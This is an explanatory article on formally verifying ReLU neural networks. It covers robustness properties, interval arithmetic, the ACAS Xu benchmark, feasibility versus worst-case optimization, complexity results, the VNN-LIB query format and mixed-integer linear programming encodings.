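# Formal verification of learned models: finding violations, bounding the worst case, and what can be certified at scale

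## Networks, properties and counterexamples

Formal verification of a learned model means proving, usually by computer, that the model gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Engineers already verify hardware, security protocols and distributed software this way, and *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how researchers have extended this to neural networks. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) dates the first algorithmic attempts to 2010. Those attempts dealt with networks of a few dozen neurons. Interest grew a few years later, after researchers found that a tiny change to an image could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Verification programs, or verifiers, have competed every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. These proofs take a lot of computing, so Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend them for settings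 where safety or security is at stake.

### Networks as fixed functions

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Once training stops, the weights stay the same and the network is a fixed mathematical function f. The simplest kind, a feedforward network, computes f in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies that list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function σ to every entry:

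z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

Here z_0 is the input, the last z is the output, and each entry of a layer in between is a neuron. Most verification research takes σ to be the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer often has no σ.

A ReLU neuron has two phases. When its input is positive, it is active and outputs that input unchanged; when its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs zero. If the phase of every neuron is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern of phases form a region with flat sides. A ReLU network is therefore linear on each region, and its slope can change only where some neuron changes phase.

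Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) call such models piecewise linear in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. The class also includes networks with convolutions, which are linear, and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. Max pooling reduces to ReLUs because max(x, y) = max(x − y, 0) + y. The class excludes networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because those functions curve.

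Each linear formula is easy to reason about, but a network can have a huge number of them. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n phase patterns, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns never occur, and over a small set of inputs many neurons keep one phase. Neurons that can take either phase are called unstable, and they make verification hard. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a property is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

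### Properties and counterexamples

A property consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It holds if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y. One counterexample refutes the property, but a proof has to cover all of X, which usually contains infinitely many points.

The most studied property is local robustness. For an image x0 that a classifier labels correctly, X contains every image that differs from x0 by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains every output in which the correct label has the highest score. If the property holds, no change of at most ε per pixel can alter the classification of x0. The property is called local because a proof covers only the images in X.

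A global property covers the model's whole input space. One example is global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within a distance δ of each other receive scores within ε of each other. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, express this using two copies of the network whose inputs differ slightly. This doubles the number of neurons, and the inputs are no longer limited to a small region, which would keep many neurons stable. *Reluplex* could prove the property only for small networks. Many useful properties fall between local and global, covering a large region that is not centred on a particular input.

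Solvers receive a description of a counterexample and search for one that fits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the competition writes its specifications in this form. The verdict "sat", short for satisfiable, therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers tend to reverse the two because "unsat" sounds like a failure.

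A small network from Bunel and colleagues makes the definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons, a and b:

- s = x1 + x2
- a = max(s, 0)
- b = max(−s, 0)
- y = −a − b

The property to prove is that y is greater than −5 for every allowed input. A counterexample would be a pair (x1, x2) in the square for which y is −5 or less.

The network is small enough to check by hand. If s is zero or positive, then a = s and b = 0, so y = −s. If s is negative, then a = 0 and b = −s, so y = s. In both cases y = −|s|, and the network has two linear pieces that meet along the line x1 + x2 = 0. Each input lies between −2 and 2, so s lies between −4 and 4, and the lowest possible y is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The property therefore holds. Its margin, the distance between the worst value of y and the value at which the property fails, is −4 −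 (−5) = 1.

### What testing and attacks can establish

The usual way to check a model is to run it on many inputs and look at the results. This can find real violations, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the same inputs again. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the method's limit: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". There are infinitely many untested inputs between any two tested ones.

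Random tests can easily miss violations, even in the network with only two inputs. For example, the property y > −3.9 is false, but the violations fill only two small triangles in opposite corners of the square, with a combined area of 0.01 out of 16. About one random test in 1,600 would find a violation.

The standard gradient-based attack, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and computes which small change would lower the score fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. In the example, a search started at (0.5, 0.5) increases both inputs until it reaches (2, 2), where y = −4. If the software follows the usual convention that a ReLU has slope zero at zero, a search started at the origin stays there, at y = 0, the highest value the network can produce. To reduce the risk of getting stuck, attackers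 restart the search from many random points.

The attack from (0.5, 0.5) found the exact worst case, −4, but we know that no lower value exists only from the algebra, not from the run itself. We don't have such algebra for a large network, so when an attack fails, we can't tell whether there is no counterexample or the attack missed it.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that even a very heavy attack can miss counterexamples that exist. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs near the edge of the allowed region, while correctly classifying the inputs that attacks turned up during training. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a bundle of several attack methods. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two of the networks,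 the estimated average distance from a planted input to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 and 0.00073, in regions that allowed changes of up to 0.5 and 0.2, so the attacks had to find very thin regions of misclassified inputs.

The result shows that a failed attack is not a proof, however long it ran. But Zhou and colleagues built these networks to defeat attacks, so the result does not estimate how often ordinary training produces such pockets.

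### Soundness, completeness and interval arithmetic

A verifier can return three answers: the property holds, the property fails, or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls soundness and completeness the most important basis for classifying verifiers from a safety perspective.

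A sound but incomplete method is useful if it proves many true properties quickly. Soundness alone is not enough, because a program that answered "unknown" to everything would also be sound. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that such methods generally compute a set of outputs larger than the real one. The property holds if every output in the enlarged set is acceptable, since that set includes all the real outputs. If the enlarged set contains an unacceptable output, the real network may or may not produce it.

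Interval arithmetic is the simplest method of this sort. It replaces each number in the network with a range and passes the ranges forward, layer by layer. To add two ranges, add their lower ends and add their upper ends. To negate a range, swap its ends and change their signs. To apply a ReLU, apply it to both ends. The cost is close to that of running the network twice. On the example it gives the following:

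| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| s = x1 + x2 | [−4, 4] | [−4, 4] |
| a = max(s, 0) | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| b = max(−s, 0) | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| y = −a − b | [−8, 0] | [−4, 0] |

Every row except the last is exact. There, the method proves only that y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove y > −5, so a sound verifier that relied on it would have to return "unknown" even though the property is true.

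The value −8 would require a = 4 and b = 4 together, but a = 4 only when s = 4, and b = 4 only when s = −4. Both neurons depend on the same sum, and their ranges don't record that dependence. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1]. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this the dependency problem and describes two remedies. One is to carry formulas in the inputs through the layers instead of numbers, and the other is to split the input set into smaller pieces.

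In the example, splitting the square in half at x1 = 0 improves the bound from −8 to −6, which is still too weak. If we split each half again at x2 = 0, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −4 on all four quarters. This proves the property, and −4 is also the exact minimum. The proof takes four passes instead of one, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly when a network has hundreds of inputs.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove without such help. The theorem still applies if a different network is trained, though doing so may move the unprovable specification somewhere that matters less.

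### ACAS Xu, the standard real case

The field's most familiar test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers scored the possible manoeuvres in millions of encounters to find the best one for each, and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the table at over 2 gigabytes, even after many of its entries were removed. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes.

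To speed up the calculation, a later version replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

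Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but argue that these cannot rule out faults in a continuous network. Spread evenly over five inputs, 1.5 million points would cover only about 17 values per input.

They instead wrote ten properties for the networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and it requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the lowest score, which is the best. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. A counterexample would be any input in that region for which the network advises the aircraft to carry on. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

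The ten properties have remained in use longer than the prototype. Ladner and colleagues still include them in the 2026 competition as 186 queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds, although some of these queries once took days. The networks are tiny by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in that competition has 138 million.

Property 3 is also narrow, because it excludes only one advisory. A network that turned the aircraft towards the intruder would still satisfy it. At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, which leaves little time for any turn to help. Katz and colleagues do not prove that an aircraft following the networks' advisories will avoid a collision, and leave this to future work.

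## Asking whether a violation exists or how bad the worst case is

Katz and colleagues proved property 3, that no input in the region gives "clear of conflict" the best score. This yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the networks come to giving it the best score. The margin matters to an engineer because a network that satisfies a property only narrowly could lose it after a small change to its weights. A verifier can determine only whether a property holds, or it can compute the worst case, which also shows whether the property holds.

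### The two problems

Write C for the set of allowed inputs, and suppose the network f has one output and the property requires f(x) > 0 for every x in C. The two problems are then:

- **Feasibility:** does C contain an x with f(x) ≤ 0?
- **Optimization:** what is m, the minimum of f(x) over all x in C?

Networks of the kind described above are continuous, so the minimum m exists if C is bounded and includes its edges. A counterexample exists exactly when m ≤ 0. If m is positive, it is the margin by which the property holds. In the two-input network from the previous section, the property y > −5 becomes f(x) = y + 5 > 0. The lowest y is −4, so m = 1.

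A minimum of exactly zero counts as a failure because the property requires a strictly positive output. This detail caused errors in an experiment described below.

### Turning a property into one output

Most properties involve several outputs and several conditions. Bunel and colleagues reduce them to a single number by adding layers to the end of the network:

| Part of the property | Layer to add | Number that must be positive |
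|---|---|---|
| c·y > b, a linear condition on the outputs y | Linear, with weights c and constant −b | c·y − b |
| a > 0 or b > 0 | Maximum | max(a, b) |
| a > 0 and b > 0 | Minimum, computed as −max(−a, −b) | min(a, b) |

Stacking these layers handles any combination of "and" and "or". Local robustness for a classifier with ten labels is an "and" because the correct label must score higher than each of the nine wrong labels. The new output is the smallest of the nine differences found by subtracting a wrong label's score from the correct label's score. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is an "or" because at least one of the other four advisories must score lower than "clear of conflict". Its new output is the largest of the four differences found by subtracting another advisory's score from the score for "clear of conflict".

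Max layers reduce to ReLUs, as noted earlier. So that both numbers pass through the same layer, Bunel and colleagues use

max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + max(b − l, 0) + l

where l is any lower bound on b. The second ReLU is always active, so it adds no cases to the search. Taking the smallest of nine differences requires eight pairwise comparisons and therefore adds at most eight unstable neurons.

A property can be split into separate queries, as Katz and colleagues did, or combined into one. A counterexample to robustness is an input to which the network assigns any wrong label, so splitting the property would take nine queries for ten labels, one for each wrong label. Agate, a new entrant described in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition, uses the combined version. It merges the network and the whole specification into one model before it starts solving.

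The added layers let one program handle every such property, though they do not make the problem easier. The sign of a single minimum then shows whether the property holds.

### Recovering the minimum from yes-or-no answers

Binary search can find the minimum of y using a solver that only answers feasibility queries. For a given threshold t, the solver checks whether any allowed input gives y ≤ t. "Sat" means the minimum is at most t, and "unsat" means it is greater. Setting t to the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range with each query.

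In the example, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −8, and running the network at the origin gives y = 0, so the minimum lies between −8 and 0. The search begins as follows:

| Query | Is y ≤ t possible? | Answer | Remaining range for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = −4 | sat | −8 to −4 |
| 2 | t = −6 | unsat | −6 to −4 |
| 3 | t = −5 | unsat | −5 to −4 |
| 4 | t = −4.5 | unsat | −4.5 to −4 |

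If the starting range has width R, k queries reduce it to R/2^k. To reach a precision of δ, k must be at least log2(R/δ). Here R is 8, so a precision of 0.01 takes ten queries, 0.001 takes 13, and one millionth takes 23. A "sat" answer can speed up the search, because it comes with an input whose output may be well below t.

The third query is the original property, y > −5. An engineer who wants only the verdict can ask that query and stop.

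The later queries also tend to be harder than the early ones, because their thresholds are closer to the minimum. Bunel and colleagues tested this on small networks that predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They varied only the threshold, which let them control the margin by which the property was true or false. Solvers settled both true and false properties easily when the margin was large, but took much longer when it was small. A solver that minimises directly has the same difficulty near the optimum, but it can keep its earlier bounds instead of starting a new query.

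### Verdicts, margins and partial results

A feasibility query is enough when a requirement is fixed in advance and engineers need only a proof or a counterexample.

The minimum also shows how much stricter the requirement could be. Once we know that the lowest y is −4, we know without another proof that y > −4.5 also holds. This saves a lot of repeated work if the requirement changes often or nobody has settled on a threshold yet.

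Margins can also rank models, but only if the outputs are on the same scale. Multiplying a classifier's last layer by ten changes none of its labels but makes every margin ten times larger. The comparison makes more sense for networks trained to reproduce the same table of scores. Scale also matters within a single property that combines conditions in different units, because the minimum depends on how the engineer scaled each condition.

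Another advantage of optimization is that it still bounds the minimum when time runs out. Suppose a solver has split the example's square once, which gives y ≥ −6, and an attack has found the point (2, 2), where y = −4. The minimum must then lie between −6 and −4. These bounds don't settle whether y > −5, but they prove y > −6.5 and disprove y > −3.5. A feasibility solver stopped then would return only "unknown". Ladner and colleagues' competition gives no points for either result, so its scores don't measure how useful a partial answer is.

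### Worst output, smallest perturbation and largest safe region

"How bad is the worst case?" can mean three different things. Take an input x0 that the network handles correctly.

- **Worst output:** fix the region C and minimise f(x) over it.
- **Smallest perturbation:** minimise the distance from x to x0, over all x with f(x) ≤ 0.
- **Largest safe region:** find the largest region around x0 that contains no x with f(x) ≤ 0.

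These questions have different answers for the example network. Suppose the property is y > −3 and x0 is the origin. The worst output over the whole square is −4, so the property fails by 1. The counterexamples are the inputs for which x1 + x2 is at least 3 or at most −3. If we measure distance by the larger of the changes in x1 and x2, the nearest counterexamples are (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of 1.5.

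Every smaller square around the origin is safe. For regions with a fixed shape and centre, the smallest perturbation and the largest safe radius are therefore the same number. If the shape can vary, the smallest perturbation no longer determines the largest safe region. The rectangle with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 strictly between −1 and 1 is also safe. Its area is 8, compared with 9 for the square of radius 1.5, but it allows the full range of x1. Neither region contains the other, so which is "largest" depends on what the engineer needs. The complete safe set has an area of 15 out of 16, and no rectangle can match it because its edges are slanted.

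The smallest perturbation does not depend on the scale of the outputs, so it is better for comparing classifiers that take the same inputs. Feasibility queries can find it by binary search over the radius, because a larger region always contains the smaller ones. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early method of this kind, which used an ordinary attack to find a first counterexample and then repeatedly called Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, to look for closer ones.

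*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the method to ten images of handwritten digits and two networks, with 90 searches on each network. For the searches that timed out, it recorded the smallest radius within which a counterexample had been found. This radius is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterexample, because the search had not proved that none is closer.

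These searches were slow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons. Reluplex could also measure distance only by the largest change to any coordinate of the input or, with an extension, by the sum of the absolute changes. Linear constraints can describe the flat-sided regions these two measures give, but not the curved region given by ordinary straight-line distance.

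### Stopping before the exact minimum

A solver rarely needs the exact minimum of f to decide whether a property holds. A lower bound on f above zero proves the property, and a single allowed input with f(x) ≤ 0 refutes it.

The work saved depends on the margin. In the example, with the network and inputs fixed, one pass of interval arithmetic is enough to prove y > −9, one split is enough for y > −7, and y > −5 needs all four quarters.

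Bunel and colleagues show that a branch-and-bound program needs only a small change to answer one question rather than the other. The program splits the problem into pieces and computes a lower bound for each. To find the minimum, it can discard a piece only if that piece's lower bound is above the best value found so far, and it continues until that value and the lowest remaining bound almost agree. To answer the feasibility question of whether a violation exists, the program sets the best value to zero at the start. It can then discard every piece whose lower bound is above zero, and it stops as soon as it finds a negative output.

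Katz and colleagues used a similar shortcut in Reluplex, which is based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. The simplex method first finds a point that satisfies the constraints and then moves to the best such point. Reluplex leaves out the second phase because determining whether a violation exists does not require it.

A solver can also combine the two approaches by minimising f and stopping once the sign of the minimum is certain. It then returns the verdict and the bounds it has reached.

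### How hard the two problems are

The feasibility problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a computer given a suitable certificate can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way.

Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange explain and repair the errors in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

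In the first half, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it. They did not show that every violated property has a counterexample with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the phases of the ReLUs as the certificate. Once every phase is fixed, linear programming can quickly find a matching input or show that none exists. Their argument also limits the number of digits needed. It also implies that the problem is easy for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, since a solver can try every combination of phases.

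The second half turns a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and each clause becomes

1 − max(1 − x1 − x2 − x3, 0)

which is 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Adding up the clauses gives the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies all of them.

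The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons meant to exclude everything except values close to 0 and 1, but it excluded nothing between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, each clause equals 1, so even a contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange replace those neurons with

max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0) − ½

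which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The original conclusion therefore stands.

The problem is hard even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Verifying such a network by plotting its graph can be impractical, because a deep network can fold its input so often that the graph has an enormous number of pieces.

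Finding the minimum is at least as hard as deciding feasibility, because we can decide feasibility by checking the minimum's sign. If the weights are rational and C is a polyhedron, the limit on digits also applies to the minimum, so binary search can find it exactly in a manageable number of feasibility queries. A fast method for either problem would therefore give a fast method for the other.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within a constant factor, however large, is NP-hard. They also show that simple enumeration is close to optimal in the worst case, assuming a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of 3SAT. The running time of enumeration is the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs times the number of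 layers.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks that run repeatedly on their own output. Estimating their worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard when the number of steps is limited. Without a limit, no algorithm can do it in every case.

A counterexample is a short certificate for "sat", but no known type of certificate for "unsat" is always short.

These complexity results all concern worst-case difficulty, so they do not predict how long a particular query will take. For example, Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks, which made the search at least ten times smaller. The complexity results are also no reason to prefer asking whether a violation exists over asking how bad the worst violation is, or the reverse.

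### An experiment on the two framings

Bunel and colleagues compared the two framings by giving the same solver the same problems in both forms. They first reported the experiment in 2017, in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, and included an updated version in the appendix of their 2020 article.

They wrote each problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which uses a variable equal to 0 or 1 to record each ReLU's phase, and solved it with the commercial program Gurobi. The encoding also needs a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's input. The main versions were:

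| Version | Task for the solver | Bounds on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Planet-feasible | Find any point with f ≤ 0 | From a linear relaxation |
| Planet-symfeasible | Find any point with f ≤ 0 | The same, but with the larger bound used in both directions |
| Interval | Find any point with f ≤ 0 | From interval arithmetic |
| Planet-opt | Minimise f, stopping at the first negative value | From a linear relaxation |

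Planet-feasible and Planet-opt are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the task. The tests also included BlackBox, a more direct encoding that minimised f, and a feasibility version of it.

One of the two problem sets, CollisionDetection, has 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Its creator produced them by binary search for the size of the safe region around training examples, so some are only barely true or barely false. The other set has 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

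On CollisionDetection, Planet-opt answered all 500 problems correctly. None of the feasibility versions did. They had enough time, but they returned false counterexamples, inputs that did not violate the property when the researchers ran them through the network. Bunel and colleagues explain that these versions stop as soon as they find a solution with a value of zero. Gurobi tolerates tiny constraint violations, which large constants in the encoding can magnify, so an output it computes as zero may actually be slightly positive. Planet-opt continues until the value is negative, which leaves some margin for error.

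The results for BlackBox are less clear. The 2017 paper says that only Planet-opt solved the whole set. The 2020 appendix says that BlackBox also solved it, but captions elsewhere in that article report that BlackBox returned incorrect counterexamples. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two Planet versions.

On ACAS Xu, the visible difference in performance came from the choice of bounds. Interval was much slower than the other versions, and Planet-symfeasible did worse than both Planet-feasible and Planet-opt. Bunel and colleagues do not report a speed advantage either for asking whether a violation exists or for asking how bad the worst case is.

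The experiment is good evidence that minimising can give more reliable counterexamples when a MILP solver works close to the boundary, but it gives no evidence that minimising is faster or that other kinds of solver behave the same way. It used very small networks and a several-year-old version of one commercial solver. The false counterexamples are also easy to detect by running the network on them.

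Feasibility solvers could avoid some of these errors by requiring a clearly negative output, such as f ≤ −0.001. An "unsat" answer would then prove only that f is greater than −0.001, so the solver could miss a real counterexample where f is very close to zero. Planet-opt does not need a cutoff set in advance, but it still relies on the solver's arithmetic.

### VNN-LIB, the standard query format

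Most verifiers take their queries in a shared language called VNN-LIB, which uses the feasibility framing. A query describes the network's inputs and outputs and lists assertions about them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define it as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true. Apart from a line giving the version number, the running example looks like this:

```
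(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 2.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] -5.0))
```

The last line describes the violation, y ≤ −5, rather than the property itself.

VNN-LIB has no command for minimising an output. Many verifiers calculate bounds internally, but the standard answer is only a verdict, plus a satisfying input if the query is satisfiable. To find a margin using VNN-LIB alone, a user has to change the number in the last line and repeat the query, as in the binary search above.

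Version 1.0 was simple enough for most tools to adopt, but it had no precise grammar or formal meaning, and developers accepted slightly different versions of it. It also assumed one network with one input array and one output array. To check properties that compare two copies of a network, such as global robustness, users first had to merge the copies into a larger network. The solver then could not easily reuse its analysis of one copy for the other.

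Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in December. The new version has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues wrote out this definition in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. A query can now cover several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can set conditions on values inside a network. It can declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as happens when engineers retrain a model or round its weights to save memory.

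Version 2.0 also makes users state the number type. Deployed networks compute with numbers of limited precision, but many verifiers treat those numbers as exact reals. A user who declares the type "real", as in the example, lets the solver do this and accepts that its verdict may not hold for the deployed network.

Verifiers quickly added support for version 2.0. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions. Four benchmarks in the extended track, containing 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries, came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new queries and fell back to version 1.0 on input they did not recognise. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

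## Mixed-integer linear programming

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and solvers can handle very large ones. A ReLU network doesn't fit this form, because each unstable neuron can be in either of two phases. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents each neuron's phase with a variable equal to 0 or 1, so a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can verify the network.

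### Encoding one ReLU

Let z be a neuron's input and v = max(z, 0) its output, and suppose we know bounds l ≤ z ≤ u. A stable neuron is already linear, with v = 0 if u ≤ 0 and v = z if l ≥ 0. For an unstable neuron, where l is negative and u is positive, we add a variable d that must equal 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use these four constraints in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*:

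- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u·d
- v ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 gives the active phase. The last constraint becomes v ≤ z, which together with v ≥ z forces v = z. Since v cannot be negative, neither can z. The third constraint becomes v ≤ u, which has no effect because z never exceeds u.

Setting d = 0 gives the inactive phase. The third constraint becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and v ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last constraint becomes v ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z ≥ l. When z = 0, either value of d is allowed and gives v = 0.

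This is called the big-M encoding, after the large constant M that modellers traditionally use to switch a constraint off. Here the constants are u and −l. Some encodings use a single M for both, which is valid as long as M is at least as large as each.

### The triangle relaxation

Now let d take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z don't involve d, so they stay as they are. The other two limit v from above. As d increases, u·d rises and z − l(1 − d) falls, so v can be largest where the two are equal:

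u·d = z − l(1 − d), which gives d = (z − l)/(u − l)

Substituting this into v ≤ u·d gives

v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of v against z, the three remaining constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the real neuron cannot produce any other point in the triangle. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and describes it as a folklore result.

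The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so it shrinks when either bound gets tighter. Bounds of −4 and 4 give an area of 8, while −6 and 6 give 18.

### How a MILP solver searches

A MILP solver first solves the linear relaxation of the whole problem, in which each binary variable d can take any value between 0 and 1. Every feasible solution of the original problem is also feasible in the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If every d in the relaxation's solution is 0 or 1, that solution is also feasible in the original problem, so its value is the true minimum and the solver stops.

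Otherwise the solver picks a fractional d and branches into two subproblems, one with d = 0 and one with d = 1. Fixing d replaces that neuron's triangle with one of its two straight pieces, so the bounds in the subproblems are at least as tight as before and usually tighter. Repeating this produces a tree with a linear program at each node.

The solver also keeps an incumbent, the best feasible solution found so far. Running the network on any allowed input produces a feasible solution. As in the branch-and-bound search described earlier, the solver discards any subproblem whose lower bound is no better than the incumbent's value. The gap is the difference between that value and the lowest bound among the open subproblems, usually reported as a percentage. When the gap reaches zero, the incumbent is optimal.

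Solvers can also tighten a relaxation without branching by adding cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear constraint that every solution with whole-number d satisfies but the current fractional solution violates.

### Why tight bounds decide the speed

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how much the constants matter. It has s = x1 + x2, a = max(s, 0), b = max(−s, 0) and y = −a − b, and the property to prove is y > −5. Suppose we encode both neurons with the same constant M, so that l = −M and u = M. Since s lies between −4 and 4, any M of at least 4 is valid. The triangle constraints are

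a ≤ (s + M)/2 and b ≤ (−s + M)/2

Adding them cancels s and gives a + b ≤ M, so y ≥ −M. The relaxation reaches this value at s = 0 with a = b = M/2.

With M = 4, the first linear program gives y ≥ −4, which proves the property, and −4 is also the exact minimum of y. Interval arithmetic gave only y ≥ −8 for the same network.

With M = 6, the first bound is only −6, so the solver has to branch. If it sets d = 0 for neuron a, then a = 0 and s is at most zero. The constraint on b still allows b = (4 + 6)/2 = 5 when s = −4, so the bound is −5. This doesn't prove the property, which requires y to be strictly greater than −5. The branch with d = 1 gives the same bound by symmetry. The solver gets −4 only after it also branches on neuron b.

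| M | Bound at the start | Bound with a's phase fixed | Bound with both phases fixed | Linear programs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | not needed | not needed | 1 |
| 5.5 | −5.5 | −4.75 | not needed | 3 |
| 6 | −6 | −5 | −4 | 7 |
| 100 | −100 | −52 | −4 | 7 |

These counts are for plain branching. A commercial solver would probably tighten the loose constant in such a small problem. In a deep network, good bounds are harder to find, and each additional neuron that needs branching can double the size of the tree. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds an unnecessary binary variable.

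A constant that is too small is worse because it makes the encoding wrong. With M = 3, the constraints exclude every input for which s is above 3 or below −3. The solver would then return −3 as a lower bound on y, although the network outputs −4 at (2, 2).

### MIPVerify

Tjeng and colleagues designed their verifier, MIPVerify, to get good bounds with little computation. It bounds each neuron's input in stages, which they call progressive bound tightening. MIPVerify first uses interval arithmetic. If this shows that the neuron is stable, it stops there, since a tighter bound would not improve the encoding. Otherwise, it solves linear programs that maximise and minimise the neuron's input over the relaxed earlier layers. The first layer never needs these linear programs, because its inputs vary independently, which makes interval arithmetic exact there.

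MIPVerify applies the same idea to labels. If the highest possible score for a wrong label is below the lowest possible score for some other label, the wrong label can never have the highest score, so the solver can skip it.

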